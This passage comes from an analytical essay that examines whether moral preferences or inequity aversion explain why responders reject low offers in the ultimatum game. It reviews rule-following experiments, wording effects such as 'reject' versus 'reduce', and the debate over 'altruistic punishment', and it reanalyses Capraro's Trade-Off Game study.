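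The task is noisy because of its low ceiling, and it also measures patience, which has little to do with norms. But noise weakens every correlation that involves waiting time, so it cannot by itself explain why the correlation was 0.19 among dictators and 0.03 among responders. The gap could be due to chance or to a real difference between the games.

A cleaner measure of rule-following should help to settle the question. *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) proposed one without traffic lights or waiting. Participants drag balls one at a time into a yellow bucket, which pays 10 cents per ball, or a blue bucket, which pays 5. The instructions say the rule is to use the blue bucket. With 100 balls, always obeying the rule reduces earnings from 10 dollars to 5. The number of balls in the blue bucket gives a finer scale than waiting time,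 although many participants still chose one bucket for every ball.

Among 1,090 people tested in Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States, the distributions of rule-following had similar shapes in all five countries. The correlation between rule-following and giving in the dictator game rose to 0.31 among 180 people. If cleaner measurement accounts for the whole increase, it multiplied the correlation by about 1.6, and the same improvement would raise the correlation for responders from 0.03 to only 0.05. Even 0.05 may be too high. The new dictator game had participants move balls between two buckets, as they had just done in the rule-following task, so part of the increase may come from the similarity between the two screens.

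The correlation was 0.51 among 70 Americans and 0.42 among 44 Dutch participants, but only 0.06 among 66 Canadians. Raters from the United States and Canada agreed that an equal split was the most appropriate choice, so a correlation near zero can occur in a sample of this size even when the norm is clear. The near-zero correlation among 69 responders could therefore have occurred without any disagreement about the norm.

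Disagreement is also a problem for the larger claim. Suppose some people believe that a responder should accept anything, and others that she should refuse anything below half. Strong regard for norms would then make responders in the second camp refuse, but it would not affect those in the first. Average thresholds should still rise with φ, but more slowly, which is compatible with the data. But without a shared norm of refusing, social norms cannot explain why so many responders refuse the same low offers. Ben's personal conviction could still be a reason for him to refuse, but neither the ratings nor the traffic lights measure it directly.

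The model treats φ as independent of what a person believes the norm to be, but the two may be related. In the 2018 experiment, among 88 participants who rated choices in the dictator game, those who broke the bucket rule more often judged selfish choices less inappropriate than rule-followers did. Rule-breakers may have convinced themselves that the norm was milder to excuse their own behaviour. If the same is true of responders, a person who rarely obeys rules might accept 2 euros both because she minds impropriety less and because she thinks accepting is perfectly proper. To separate these two reasons, researchers would have to measure beliefs about the norm, regard for rules and acceptance thresholds in the same people.

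By July 2025, the database EconPapers listed 178 citations of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's original paper. Nobody seems to have repeated its ultimatum game, and the 2018 study did not include rejection thresholds.

### Whether obeying an arbitrary rule is moral

Even if a larger experiment found that rule-followers set higher thresholds, its value as evidence for moral preferences would depend on why people obey a pointless rule in a laboratory.

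Participants may wait because they think the experimenter wants them to. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect and usually treat it as a flaw. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept the description but argue that it is not a flaw, because someone who gives up 2 euros to please the experimenter is showing the sensitivity to other people's expectations that the task is meant to measure.

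The reply is reasonable if the question is about social norms in general, but less convincing if it is about moral preferences, since a person can go along with an authority's wishes without thinking them right. Such compliance may also explain why the task might fail to predict rejections. At the traffic lights, the experimenter states a rule, and when he leaves it out, the share who always wait drops from 62.5% to 12.5%. In the ultimatum game, nobody tells the responder to refuse low offers, so a participant who mainly wants to comply has no instruction to follow.

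Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) separate some of the reasons for obeying in *Why people follow rules*. They ran a simpler version of the task online with 14,034 participants in all. Each participant moved a circle past one traffic light to a finishing line while a one-dollar endowment shrank by five cents a second. The light turned green after twelve seconds. Participants were anonymous and alone, and those who waited for green gave up about half of their possible earnings.

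In the basic experiment, 70% of participants obeyed the rule. When participants first answered questions about how much they could earn by breaking it, 58% obeyed. Some people therefore obey partly because they have not thought about the money they give up. In an abstract version, with a grey waiting area and a cross in place of the traffic light, 60% obeyed, so habits from real roads explain little of the obedience. In a laboratory replication with 103 students, 60% also obeyed, close to what Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had found.

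Gächter and colleagues then tested how much obedience depends on other people. They asked new participants whether they would obey the rule in five cases, from one where hardly anybody disapproves of breaking it to one where nearly everybody does. Obedience was 35% in the first case and 56% in the last. Across the five cases, 19% always obeyed and 29% never did. When the cases instead varied how many others obeyed, 20% always obeyed and 34% never did. Pooling these results with a later replication, the researchers estimate that about 23% of people obey whatever others do or think. Another 30% or so obey once enough others do, or once enough others disapprove of disobedience.

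People who obey rules regardless of what others do are the most likely to be acting on a principle of their own. Those who obey when others do are following a social norm, in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's sense. A score on the traffic-light task does not distinguish between the two groups, but they should behave differently as responders. If Ben acts on principle, he would keep his threshold of 40 even after learning that most people accept 20, whereas a conditional rule-follower would lower hers. When the sample includes both kinds of people, and raters see thresholds of 2 and 8 euros as about equally appropriate, there is little reason to expect waiting time to predict thresholds well.

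The interpretation of the 23% is open to question. In the University of Amsterdam's press release *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Lucas Molleman, one of the three researchers, attributes rule-following partly to a "sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". The experiments show that some people keep obeying when told that others do not care, but not what those people believe about legitimacy. To measure norms, Gächter and colleagues asked participants what most people would find appropriate and deliberately did not ask for their own views. Unconditional obedience could come from conviction, habit or a dislike of trouble.

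In another of their experiments, the researchers provisionally donated one dollar to the Red Cross before the task and cancelled the donation if the participant walked on red. The rate of obedience rose by about seven percentage points, from 55% to 61% after rounding. Among separate participants who answered the questions about what others do and think, the share who obeyed in every case rose from about 27% to 39%. So more people follow a rule regardless of others when breaking it hurts someone. This looks more like moral concern than obeying an arbitrary instruction does, and the original traffic-light task cannot measure it because nobody is hurt in that task.

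Respect for rules also changes more easily than a moral conviction should. Gächter and colleagues let some participants watch replays of earlier players on the same screen. About 77% obeyed the rule when they saw nobody else, but only 55% did after seeing six people break it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* that seeing others break rules leads people to break them more. Still, most participants obeyed even after seeing six people break the rule, and they may have done so on principle.

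Obeying a rule may be part of morality even when it seems pointless. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that societies adopt rules without exceptions because it is often unclear whether someone has failed to cooperate or had a good excuse. Rules that allow exceptions encourage people to make excuses. On this view, waiting at an empty crossing is reasonable, because the habit of making no exceptions is what makes the rule useful.

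That may explain why people come to respect rules as such, but not every rule they respect is a moral one. Gächter and colleagues point out that people also obey rules that require harm, including orders to commit atrocities. Refusing 3 euros out of 16 is closer to morality than waiting at a light on a screen, because the responder is reacting to how another person has treated her. A more direct measure would ask people about their moral values. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had their participants fill in a moral questionnaire, which Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara later used to predict the lowest offers participants would accept.

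## What changes when rejecting is called reducing the other's payoff

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov compared people who differ in how much they care about rules. Eriksson and colleagues instead gave randomly formed groups the same choice in different words, so any difference between the groups could come only from the wording or chance.

### The same choice in two descriptions

Suppose again that a proposer offers 25 dollars out of 100. The experimenter now tells the responder that she can pay her 25 dollars to reduce the proposer's payoff by three times as much, instead of asking her to accept or reject. If she doesn't pay, she has 25 and he has 75. If she pays, she has 25 − 25 = 0 and he has 75 − 3 × 25 = 0. These are the same two outcomes as accepting and rejecting in the standard game.

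Eriksson and colleagues call these descriptions the rejection frame and the reduction frame. The payoffs are the same in both frames, so a responder who is inequity-averse, spiteful or selfish should make the same choice in both.

Experimenters had used both descriptions for years, but in different games. In the ultimatum game, they ask people to accept or reject an offer. In public goods games with punishment, they let players pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed little, usually at this same rate of one to three. Researchers often wrote about the two acts as if they were the same behaviour.

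Eriksson and colleagues predicted that people would judge reducing the proposer's payoff more harshly than rejecting the offer, and would do it less often, because they would see the two differently. Shoppers often turn down offers because the price is too high, and they hardly think of this as harming the seller. A responder may likewise see the proposer's loss as a side effect of refusing a poor offer. Paying to reduce the proposer's payoff is harder to see that way. People tend to recoil from harming someone directly, even for a good end, and they may also think that punishment is a job for the authorities.

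### How often people gave up the money

They ran five experiments with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and no one took part in more than one. In the first, 400 people imagined being offered $25 out of $100. Among those who read the rejection frame, 41% said they would reject the offer, while 20% of those who read the reduction frame said they would pay to reduce the other player's payoff.

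The second experiment, with 168 people, used real money. Each participant learned that another player had kept 1.50 dollars out of 2 and left them 50 cents. The experimenters had given the other player no choice, so that every responder would face the same split, but responders did not know this when they decided. This time 39% rejected the offer when the choice was called rejecting, and 24% did so when it was called paying to reduce the other player's payoff.

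In these two experiments, the frames differed in more than the name of the act. The rejection frame said the players would "not receive" the money, and the reduction frame said they would "lose" it. Most people mind losing a sum more than failing to gain it, so they might have avoided the reduction option for that reason alone. So for the third experiment, with 200 people and imagined money, Eriksson and colleagues rewrote the rejection frame to say that both players would lose the money. The gap narrowed to 32% against 20%, with a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

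With about 100 people in each group, an experiment has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points, so the third result alone is weak evidence in either direction. Pooling the three experiments gives roughly 38% for rejecting and 21% for reducing, a gap of 17 points (plausibly 11 to 24). After the rewording, the reduction rate barely changed, while the rejection rate was nine points lower than in the first experiment. Chance could explain that drop, but mentioning losses may also have accounted for part of the original gap.

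Other research on gains and losses does not settle this. *Framing the ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Zhou and Wu in which the players had to share a loss, and rejecting meant that both lost the full amount. Responders rejected unfair divisions more often than when sharing a gain, but dividing a loss differs from paying to take away someone's winnings. The review *Game Theory Paradigm* also covers an experiment that found no significant effect of gain and loss frames.

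Even in the third experiment, the two frames differed in more than the verb. In the reduction frame, the money seems to belong to the players already, so a responder who pays to reduce the proposer's payoff is taking something from him. She can also leave things as they are, whereas in the standard game she has to accept or reject his offer.

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, recall that people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when it is called the Community Game than when it is called the Wall Street Game. The name may lead players to expect more cooperation from each other, which is a common explanation of framing effects. This explanation does not apply to a responder in the ultimatum game, because she moves last and has nothing left to predict. If the wording changes her choice, it must change what she wants, what she thinks is right, or how she sees the situation.

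All the evidence for the gap between rejecting and reducing comes from one team and one online population. Nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison, and in 2025 Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara listed it as one of the two studies closest to their own. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the effects of language on decisions have been replicated many times in the past five years, but in other contexts. These replications make it more believable that wording matters in general, but they don't show how large the effect is for responders.

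### The reasons participants gave

After choosing, participants in the first two experiments picked their main motive from a list that included punishing the proposer, being fair, doing the morally right thing, earning as much as possible, defying the proposer and protecting themselves.

Only 8% of those who rejected chose "it's the morally right thing to do", about six people out of 80 in the first experiment and two out of 26 in the second. None of the 63 people who paid to reduce the other player's payoff chose it, nor did any of the 155 who accepted the offer. The answer was common only among those who declined to reduce, 26% of whom chose it in the first experiment and 31% in the second. They had kept the same 25 dollars, or 50 cents, as the people who accepted.

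The 8% figure probably understates how many rejecters had a moral motive, because participants could pick only one answer and "to be fair" was also on the list. In the first experiment 29% of rejecters chose that answer, and in the second 46% did. Some of them may have meant that an unequal split is wrong, and others that they disliked it. If all of them had a moral motive, the moral share of rejections would be about 36% in the first experiment and 54% in the second. People who rejected "to punish" may also have thought that the proposer deserved it. The list cannot separate moral preferences from inequity aversion, and was not designed to.

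Eriksson and colleagues worried that they had not offered enough reasons for leaving the other player's payoff alone, and that people had reported only the motives behind the choice they had made. In the third experiment they therefore gave everyone lists of reasons for and against, and asked for the most relevant reasons on both sides. Moral reasons for acting remained rare. "It seems morally right" was the main reason for 3% of people to reject and for 4% to reduce. As the main reason not to reduce, 19% said that it seemed morally wrong and 14% said that it was not their role to mete out punishment. The corresponding figures for not rejecting were 4% and 5%. In total, a third of participants gave an objection of principle to reducing, but fewer than a tenth gave one to rejecting.

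The wording also changed what people thought the act was for. Among those who gave up the money, 22% of rejecters and 59% of reducers did it mainly to punish in the first experiment, and 38% and 58% in the second. Reducers were less likely than rejecters to choose "to be fair", and only 21% of them did in each experiment.

These percentages describe only people who gave up the money, and there were many fewer of them in the reduction groups. Eriksson and colleagues do not report the motives as shares of all participants, but those shares can be calculated from their figures. In the first experiment, about 9% of the rejection group rejected to punish, and about 12% of the reduction group reduced the other's payoff to punish. In the second, the shares were about 15% and 14%. The desire to punish therefore seems to have persisted despite the change of wording. People who acted "to be fair" made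 up about 12% of the rejection group but 4% of the reduction group in the first experiment, and 18% and 5% in the second.

One explanation is that the harsher description put off people who wanted fairness but not those who wanted to punish. Another is that participants fitted their stated motives to the wording. Someone who has just paid to reduce a stranger's payoff may say she did it "to punish", even if she would have called the same act fair if it had been described as rejecting an offer.

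The fourth experiment tested how people interpret the two acts. Two hundred people read about a responder who rejected an offer or reduced the proposer's payoff, and chose the best explanation: that she was angry and wanted to punish the proposer, that she preferred a fair outcome, that she disliked having someone else decide and wanted to assert her independence, or something else. They chose anger and punishment 37% of the time for rejecting and 66% of the time for reducing. Most people therefore did not see rejecting as punishment, although it costs the proposer exactly as much as reducing.

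In the fifth experiment, another 200 people rated whether giving up the money would be the morally right thing for them to do, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median was 3, the neutral point, for rejecting and 2 for reducing. The published ranks imply that a randomly chosen person asked about rejecting gave a more favourable answer than one asked about reducing about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the frames made no difference. So the effect is real but moderate, and many people judged the two acts alike.

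A median of 3 can arise because nearly everyone is indifferent, or because some people think rejecting is right and others think it is wrong. Ben thinks he ought to refuse, and many people would share his view only if opinion were divided.

### Holding back and refusing

People who declined to reduce the other player's payoff often said that reducing it was wrong, but people who rejected rarely said that rejecting was right. The moral concern in these experiments mostly keeps people from punishing, which is different from a moral concern that leads people to reject offers in the ordinary game.

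Anna hates being behind, so accepting 25 dollars out of 100 is worth −5 dollars to her, and she rejects. Suppose that deliberately hurting people also bothers her as much as losing 10 dollars, but that she feels this only when she reads "reduce", not when she reads "reject". Paying to reduce the proposer's payoff is then worth −10 dollars to her, so she keeps the 25 dollars. Her choice depends on the wording because she has a moral preference, but she rejects in the ordinary game only because she dislikes being behind.

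A group of only people like Anna would produce the whole gap between the two frames, though none of them would reject on moral grounds. The same is true of spiteful or angry responders with a scruple. Capraro was therefore right to count the experiment as causal evidence that moral concerns affect responders, but he was looking for a different effect, on the reasons for rejecting. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara describe the manipulation as one of "moral labels", which makes the two effects easier to confuse. Neither "reject" nor "reduce" is a moral word like "fair" or "selfish", and Eriksson and colleagues chose them because researchers in the field regard both as neutral.

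The results could still reflect a moral reason to reject. Ben thinks it is wrong to go along with an unfair offer. In the standard game, the proposer asks for his agreement, and Ben refuses. In the reduction frame, the other player has divided the money and nobody asks Ben to agree, so he may feel that he can keep his 25 dollars without having approved of the division. He would then reject in the standard game and do nothing in the reduction frame, and the gap between the two would partly measure how many people refuse on principle.

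People's motives suggest that this explanation accounts for only part of the 21-point difference between the groups in the first experiment. The people who rejected because it was right made up about 3% of their group, so losing all of them would account for about 3 points. The fall in the number who acted "to be fair" would add about 8 points if all of these people were like Ben. That makes about 11 points at most, unless others, such as those who acted "to defy the proposer", were also defending a principle. The people who declined to reduce the other's payoff often gave the moral reason for holding back, which fits Anna's scruple more directly.

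In Eriksson and colleagues' first experiment, about 41 of the 158 people who declined to reduce said that declining was morally right. They made up 21% of the 197 people in the reduction group. The share who gave up the money was also 21 points lower in that group than in the rejection group. If all 41 would have rejected an offer, and nobody else's choice depended on the wording, their moral concern would explain the entire difference. Eriksson and colleagues do not make this calculation.

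But the match is not as good as it looks, because many of those who declined on moral grounds to reduce the other's payoff would presumably have accepted in the rejection frame, as 59% of people did. If they were as likely to reject as everyone else, about 41% of them would have done so, and they would explain only about 9 of the 21 points. The match is weaker in the second experiment, where about 24% of the reduction group declined on moral grounds but the share who gave up the money was only about 16 points lower than in the rejection group (23.5% against 39.4%). So about a third of the moral decliners would have taken the money anyway, unless chance distorted the gap. It easily could have, because with groups of 66 and 102 the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points.

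Even a perfect match would not prove mediation, the claim that the wording changed people's moral judgments and that these judgments then changed their choices. Eriksson and colleagues showed in three experiments that wording affects choices, and in another that it affects judgments. Because different people made the judgments and the choices, it is impossible to check whether those who thought worst of reducing were also the ones who declined to do it. The people who chose did state their motives, but only after choosing. Someone who simply wants 25 dollars can say that she did not want to hurt anyone, a respectable reason that the reduction frame provides. Someone who accepts an unfair offer has no such excuse, which may be why none of the 155 who accepted called accepting morally right.

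An experimenter could ask the same people to judge whether rejecting is wrong and to choose whether to reject, with some of them judging first. The experimenter could then test whether moral judgments mediate the effect of the wording on choices, although people who have just called an act wrong may avoid it only to be consistent.

Even so, the restraint is hard to explain without some kind of moral concern. If people cared only about payoffs, they would not have mentioned wrongness so much more often in the reduction frame. In the third experiment, people who were asked for reasons on both sides also raised these objections. It is unclear how much of the gap these objections explain, and using the gap to estimate a share of ordinary rejections would require further assumptions.

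### Claiming, stealing and cheating

The results of an earlier experiment support the same conclusion. *The claiming effect* (Larrick and Blount, 1997) compared the standard ultimatum game with a version described as a shared pool from which each player makes a claim. The first player might claim 75 dollars out of 100. The second player, knowing this, then makes her own claim. If the two claims add up to no more than 100, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Claiming 25 therefore has the same result as accepting an offer of 25, and claiming more has the same result as rejecting it.

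Eriksson and colleagues report that both players were more cooperative when they made claims than when they bargained over an offer. People also judged claiming too much to be more selfish, less rational and more vindictive than rejecting an offer. Again, the same loss to both players looked worse under the unfamiliar description.

The reason may be different, however. A player who claims 50 dollars after the other has claimed 75 may mean to protest, but she looks like she is grabbing money. Larrick and Blount themselves pointed out that a claim is a fairly independent act and only an indirect way to express disapproval. Written messages collected by Xiao and Houser suggest that some responders refuse in order to tell the proposer what they think of him. If so, over-claiming is a poor way to do it. Reducing his payoff expresses disapproval very clearly, yet people avoid that too.

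The first player earns more when the game is described in terms of claims, so a self-interested first player should prefer that description. *Framing the Game* (2000) reports four studies in which people could choose between descriptions of the game and consistently failed to choose the ones that would earn them most. It attributes this partly to their concern for things like fairness and respect, and partly to their inability to predict how others would respond to each description. It therefore seems that people do not easily foresee how much the usual wording encourages a responder to refuse.

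In both comparisons, people destroyed more money under the standard wording, which asks them to accept or reject an offer. The finding that about 40% of responders reject 25 out of 100 therefore depends partly on the word "reject". Eriksson and colleagues conclude that experimenters should stop trying to find neutral language, since two descriptions that both seem neutral can lead to such different behaviour.

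Wording can also make people less selfish when they have nobody to punish. Capraro and Vanzo gave 567 people a dictator game in which they could either take 50 cents for themselves or let a stranger have it. Each participant saw the choice described with one of six verbs: "steal", "take" or "demand" for the selfish option, or "give", "donate" or "boost" for the generous one. Almost 30% let the stranger have the money when the selfish option was to "steal", compared with 5% when the generous option was to "boost".

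A group of 221 people rated each act on a scale from extremely wrong to extremely right. The larger the difference in rating between the generous and the selfish option, the more people had chosen the generous one. As in the ultimatum experiments, the raters and the choosers were different people, and there were only six wordings to compare. Only "steal" reliably led to more generosity than all the other verbs. Flattering words for the generous act had no comparable effect, so a moral word seems to have the most influence when it makes an act look wrong. Capraro and Vanzo say that the ultimatum result of Eriksson and colleagues also "appears to be driven by moral concerns", and this cautious wording fits the evidence.

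Moral words can also make people punish more. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) had students play 20 rounds, each with a new partner whose moves a computer chose. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one did, that player lost 10 cents while the other gained 20, and if neither did, nobody gained anything. Half the students chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and the other half between "A" and "B". After each round, students could spend up to 9 cents to punish the partner, who lost 10 cents for every cent spent.

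In the first experiment, with 98 students, those who had cooperated punished a partner's defection more often when it was labelled "I cheat" than when it was labelled "B". The same happened in a second experiment with 93 students. Both students who had cooperated and students who had defected punished cooperative partners just as often under either label, so the labels did not make people more eager to punish in general.

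The label also made students who had themselves defected more likely to punish a defecting partner. Researchers call this hypocritical punishment and often attribute it to spite. A purely spiteful player wants the partner to lose money, whatever the options are called, so Mieth and colleagues conclude that hypocritical punishers are at least partly outraged at a broken norm.

These results can be reconciled with those of Eriksson and colleagues because the words describe different acts. Calling what the partner did "cheating" makes the offence look worse, while calling the response "reducing the other player's payoff" makes the punishment look worse. Both results follow if people weigh the wrong of the offence against the wrong of the response. Renaming the offence is also the better test of whether moral concern drives punishment, because moral concern then favours punishing.

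The experiment on labels is still indirect evidence about the ultimatum game. Being cheated makes people angry as well as indignant, and a student who reads "I cheat" may want to retaliate without thinking that she ought to. The labels may also have made it easier to notice that the partner had defected, although students in both groups consulted the payoff table equally often. Moral words also don't affect punishment in every game. According to Mieth and colleagues, two earlier studies of public goods games found that people punished equally whether contributing meant giving money or refraining from taking it.

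They also mention an ultimatum experiment by Marchetti and colleagues that is closer to the question. Responders rejected offers more often when the experimenters described the proposer as selfish, as we would expect if people reject offers to condemn unfairness. But inequity aversion or anger could also explain this result, since people may hate being behind a selfish person more than being behind someone else, and they are likely to be angrier with him.

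### "Altruistic punishment"

If most people see a rejection as neither a punishment nor particularly moral, it seems odd that researchers often call it altruistic punishment. *Altruistic punishment in humans*, a 2002 paper by Fehr and Gächter on public goods games, made the term well known. Players in these games give up money to punish people who contribute little, and the group gains if the offenders then contribute more. Other researchers extended the term to responders who reject unfair offers. In this sense, "altruistic" means that the punisher pays and others benefit, whatever the punisher's motive.

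Eriksson and colleagues object that rejection is a poor example of either moral behavior or punishment. Their participants judged it morally neutral and mostly did not see it as punishment. Across the three experiments, the most common motive for rejecting was to be fair. Participants did see paying to reduce someone's payoff as punishment, but they judged it immoral. Eriksson and colleagues also argue that it is a mistake to infer an act's purpose from its effect. For example, a shopper who walks away from a high price does so because of the price, not to deprive the seller of a sale.

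This objection is strong against the claim that responders see themselves as doing something noble. It is weaker against the claim that rejections are altruistic in the technical sense, because an act can benefit a group and leave the person who performs it worse off even if everyone disapproves of it. Rejections are altruistic in that sense only if someone gains from them.

In a single anonymous game, nobody visibly benefits from a rejection. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point out that a rejection leaves both players worse off, so it can hardly count as prosocial. Others could benefit only if the proposer makes fairer offers to them later. *Punishment* cites a stricter, classic definition by Clutton-Brock and Parker, which requires the offender to behave more cooperatively towards the punisher afterwards, so that the punisher eventually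 gains. A rejection cannot satisfy this condition if the two players never meet again.

Evidence about who rejects also counts against the term. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found that people who had donated a kidney to a stranger rejected unfair offers no more often than ordinary people did. With only 16 donors and 28 people in the comparison group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the donors showed no sign of being keener to punish. Scores on a questionnaire about everyday good deeds, such as holding doors open, did predict rejections of moderately unfair offers. The researchers infer that people who reject may be sensitive to social norms without being especially altruistic, and they prefer the term "costly punishment". People in their survey also said such punishment should happen fairly often, a more favorable view than the neutral one that Eriksson and colleagues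 found.

Anger may also explain rejection. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* reports the result in its title for situations in which people can compensate the victim instead. The term "altruistic punishment" may still suit some rejecters, such as the unusually prosocial ones in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* who also punished on behalf of third parties. But researchers still tend to treat all rejections alike, and *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* notes that they often interpret rejection as "a form of moral punishment".

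But a rejection can be moral without being altruistic. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that people can gain from being committed to refusing low offers, because a proposer who knows about the commitment has to offer more. Evolution could therefore have favoured feelings that make people refuse even when refusing no longer benefits them, and these feelings may include a sense of right and wrong as well as anger. In the ultimatum game, the commitment doesn't serve the common good, since it only helps a responder get a larger share of a fixed sum. On this account, Ben can sincerely think he ought to refuse 25 dollars, although refusing helps nobody.

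## Separating the wish to do right from the dislike of inequality

How many people think a responder ought to refuse a low offer, such as 25 dollars out of 100, depends on how researchers ask. Capraro described an ultimatum game over 10 cents to Americans on Mechanical Turk and asked what would be morally right in each role. Of the 177 people who answered about the proposer, 92% said the right offer was half. Of the 176 who answered about the responder, 72% said half was "the morally right minimum offer for you to accept", which means that a responder should turn down 4 cents.

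Other researchers found much weaker approval of rejection. Eriksson and colleagues asked people about rejecting 25 out of 100, and the median answer was neutral. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's raters thought thresholds of 2 and 8 euros out of 16 were about equally appropriate.

The three questions allow different answers. Capraro asked participants for the right threshold as a number, so someone who thinks a responder may do as she likes had no way to say so. Half is the obvious number to pick, and the instructions made it more obvious because participants first had to work out which offer would leave both players with the same amount. Eriksson and colleagues asked about the act of rejecting, on a scale that let people call it neutral or wrong. A person might well think she is owed 5 cents out of 10 and still doubt that she should destroy all 10 because the proposer offered 4. Kimbrough and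 Vostroknutov measured a social norm, and their raters could call several thresholds equally good.

The 72% is therefore probably a high estimate of how many people think refusing low offers is right. Not all of them would act on that view, as only about half of the responders in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's experiment held out for an equal split. Capraro did not think his survey settled the question, because it showed that people see a moral side to the game but not that this makes them reject offers. To test that, he needed to identify people who care about doing right and look at their thresholds.

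### The Trade-Off Game

For this he used the Trade-Off Game, which he and David Rand had devised earlier. One player alone decides how much she and two other people receive. She can choose 13 cents for everyone, or 15 cents for herself, 23 for the second person and 13 for the third. The first option is equal, while the second is efficient in the economic sense that the total is larger, at 51 cents against 39.

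People can reasonably disagree about whether an equal or an efficient option is better, so a hint from the experimenter may decide their choice. In one version of a three-person game, everyone starts with 13 cents, and one player can "be nice", which gives her 2 cents more and the second person 10 cents more. In the other version, the three start with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and the player can "be nice" by giving up 2 cents so that everyone has 13. The available payoffs are the same in both versions, but the "nice" label moves from the efficient option to the equal one.

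The label has a large effect on choices. In two experiments by Capraro and Rand, 47% and 49% of players chose the equal option when it was labelled the nice one, but only 6% and 9% did when the efficient option was. The label also changed moral judgments. Among 369 other people who judged the game without playing it, 77% thought the equal option was right when it was labelled nice, and 86% thought the efficient option was right when that one was. Telling players that four out of five earlier participants had chosen a particular option made little difference, so expectations about others do not seem to be why players follow the label.

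Capraro and Rand also had participants play a dictator game. When the equal option was labeled nice, those who chose it gave away 40% of their money as dictators, compared with 19% for those who chose the efficient option. When the efficient option was labeled nice, those who chose it gave more (30% against 17%). A fixed preference for equality or for larger total payoffs cannot produce this reversal. Capraro and Rand concluded that a general wish to do the right thing accounts for much of the generosity in both games. In their review, Capraro and colleagues list the effect of labels in the Trade-Off Game among the findings that no theory based only on payoffs can explain.

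### Three types of player

To apply the game to rejections, Capraro assumed that each person has one of three motives and acts on it in every game. Whatever the labels, inequity-averse players choose the equal option, and self-interested players choose the efficient option because it gives them 2 extra cents. Moral players choose whichever option is labeled nice. Switching the label therefore moves only the moral players between the group that chooses the equal option and the group that chooses the efficient one. If moral players set unusually high or low thresholds as responders, the average threshold of the group they join should change.

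In the main experiment, 575 Americans on Mechanical Turk passed a test of the rules. Each played the ultimatum game as both proposer and responder, with 10 cents to divide, and named a minimum acceptable offer as responder. Between the two roles, each played the Trade-Off Game under a randomly assigned label. Capraro paid each person a 50-cent fee plus their earnings from one of the two ultimatum roles, drawn at random. The order of the two roles made no significant difference.

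The table gives the average threshold in each group as a share of the 10 cents, with the types that the model places there.

| Nice option | Chose the equal option | Chose the efficient option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41% (inequity-averse and moral) | 35% (self-interested) |
| Efficient | 38% (inequity-averse) | 34% (self-interested and moral) |

People who chose the equal option set higher thresholds than people who chose the efficient one, whichever option was labeled nice. The gap was 6 points when the equal option was labeled nice (p = 0.015) and 4 points when the efficient option was (p = 0.034). The two gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.588).

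Capraro assumed that self-interested players set lower thresholds than inequity-averse ones. The moral players' thresholds could then be below both (Case 1), equal to those of the self-interested (Case 2), in between (Case 3), equal to those of the inequity-averse (Case 4) or above both (Case 5). In Cases 2, 3 and 4, equal choosers should have the higher thresholds under both labels, as they did, so he kept those three cases and dropped the other two.

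Capraro then compared the people who chose the efficient option. When equality was labelled nice, this group should have contained only self-interested players, and their average threshold was 35%. When efficiency was labelled nice, the moral players should have joined them, and the average was 34%. Because the average barely changed, Capraro inferred that moral players set about the same thresholds as self-interested ones, which is Case 2. He concluded that people reject low offers because they dislike inequality and that moral preferences have "no causal impact" on behaviour in the game. In his discussion, he writes more cautiously that morality plays no major role, which he distinguishes from no role at all.

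### The comparison that points the other way

The first step is mistaken. In Case 5, the model doesn't predict which group has the higher threshold when efficiency is nice, so it is compatible with the pattern Capraro found. Suppose that the average threshold is 30% for self-interested players, 38% for inequity-averse players and 42% for moral players, and that there are somewhat more self-interested than moral players. When efficiency is nice, the self-interested and moral players together average about 35%, below the 38% of the inequity-averse. When equality is nice, the equal choosers also have the higher average. Case 1 is compatible with the pattern too, because it doesn't predict which group has the higher threshold when equality is nice.

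The second step would exclude Case 5, but it uses only half of the table. The same reasoning applies to the people who chose the equal option. When efficiency was nice, this group should contain only inequity-averse players, and its average threshold was 38%. When equality was nice, the moral players should have joined, and the average was 41%. They could raise it that much only if their own thresholds averaged more than 41%, which is Case 5. Capraro does not make this comparison or the calculations that follow.

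One comparison requires moral players to average 34% or less, and the other requires them to average more than 41%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so no thresholds for the three types reproduce all four averages.

The contradiction arises because, under the model, moving the label changes which option people choose but not their thresholds. The average threshold of everyone who saw one label should therefore equal that of everyone who saw the other, apart from chance. If people divided between the options as they had in Capraro and Rand's two experiments, about 48% chose the equal option when it was labelled nice and about 7% when it was not. The overall averages are then about 37.9% and 34.3%, a difference of 3.6 points.

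Chance may explain the difference, though a difference this large would be fairly unusual. Thresholds in comparable experiments by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. With that spread, two random groups of about 288 people would differ by 3.6 points or more in fewer than 2% of experiments. If rounding in the published averages exaggerated the difference, the unrounded difference could be as small as 2.6 points, and one at least that large would occur by chance in roughly 4% to 8% of experiments.

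Half of the participants stated their threshold after the Trade-Off Game, and seeing equality described as nice in that game might also have prompted them to demand a more equal share. Capraro's tests found no sign that the order mattered, but they could easily have missed an effect of several points. If that description did raise thresholds, it would be evidence for a moral influence on rejection.

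### How many people the averages rest on

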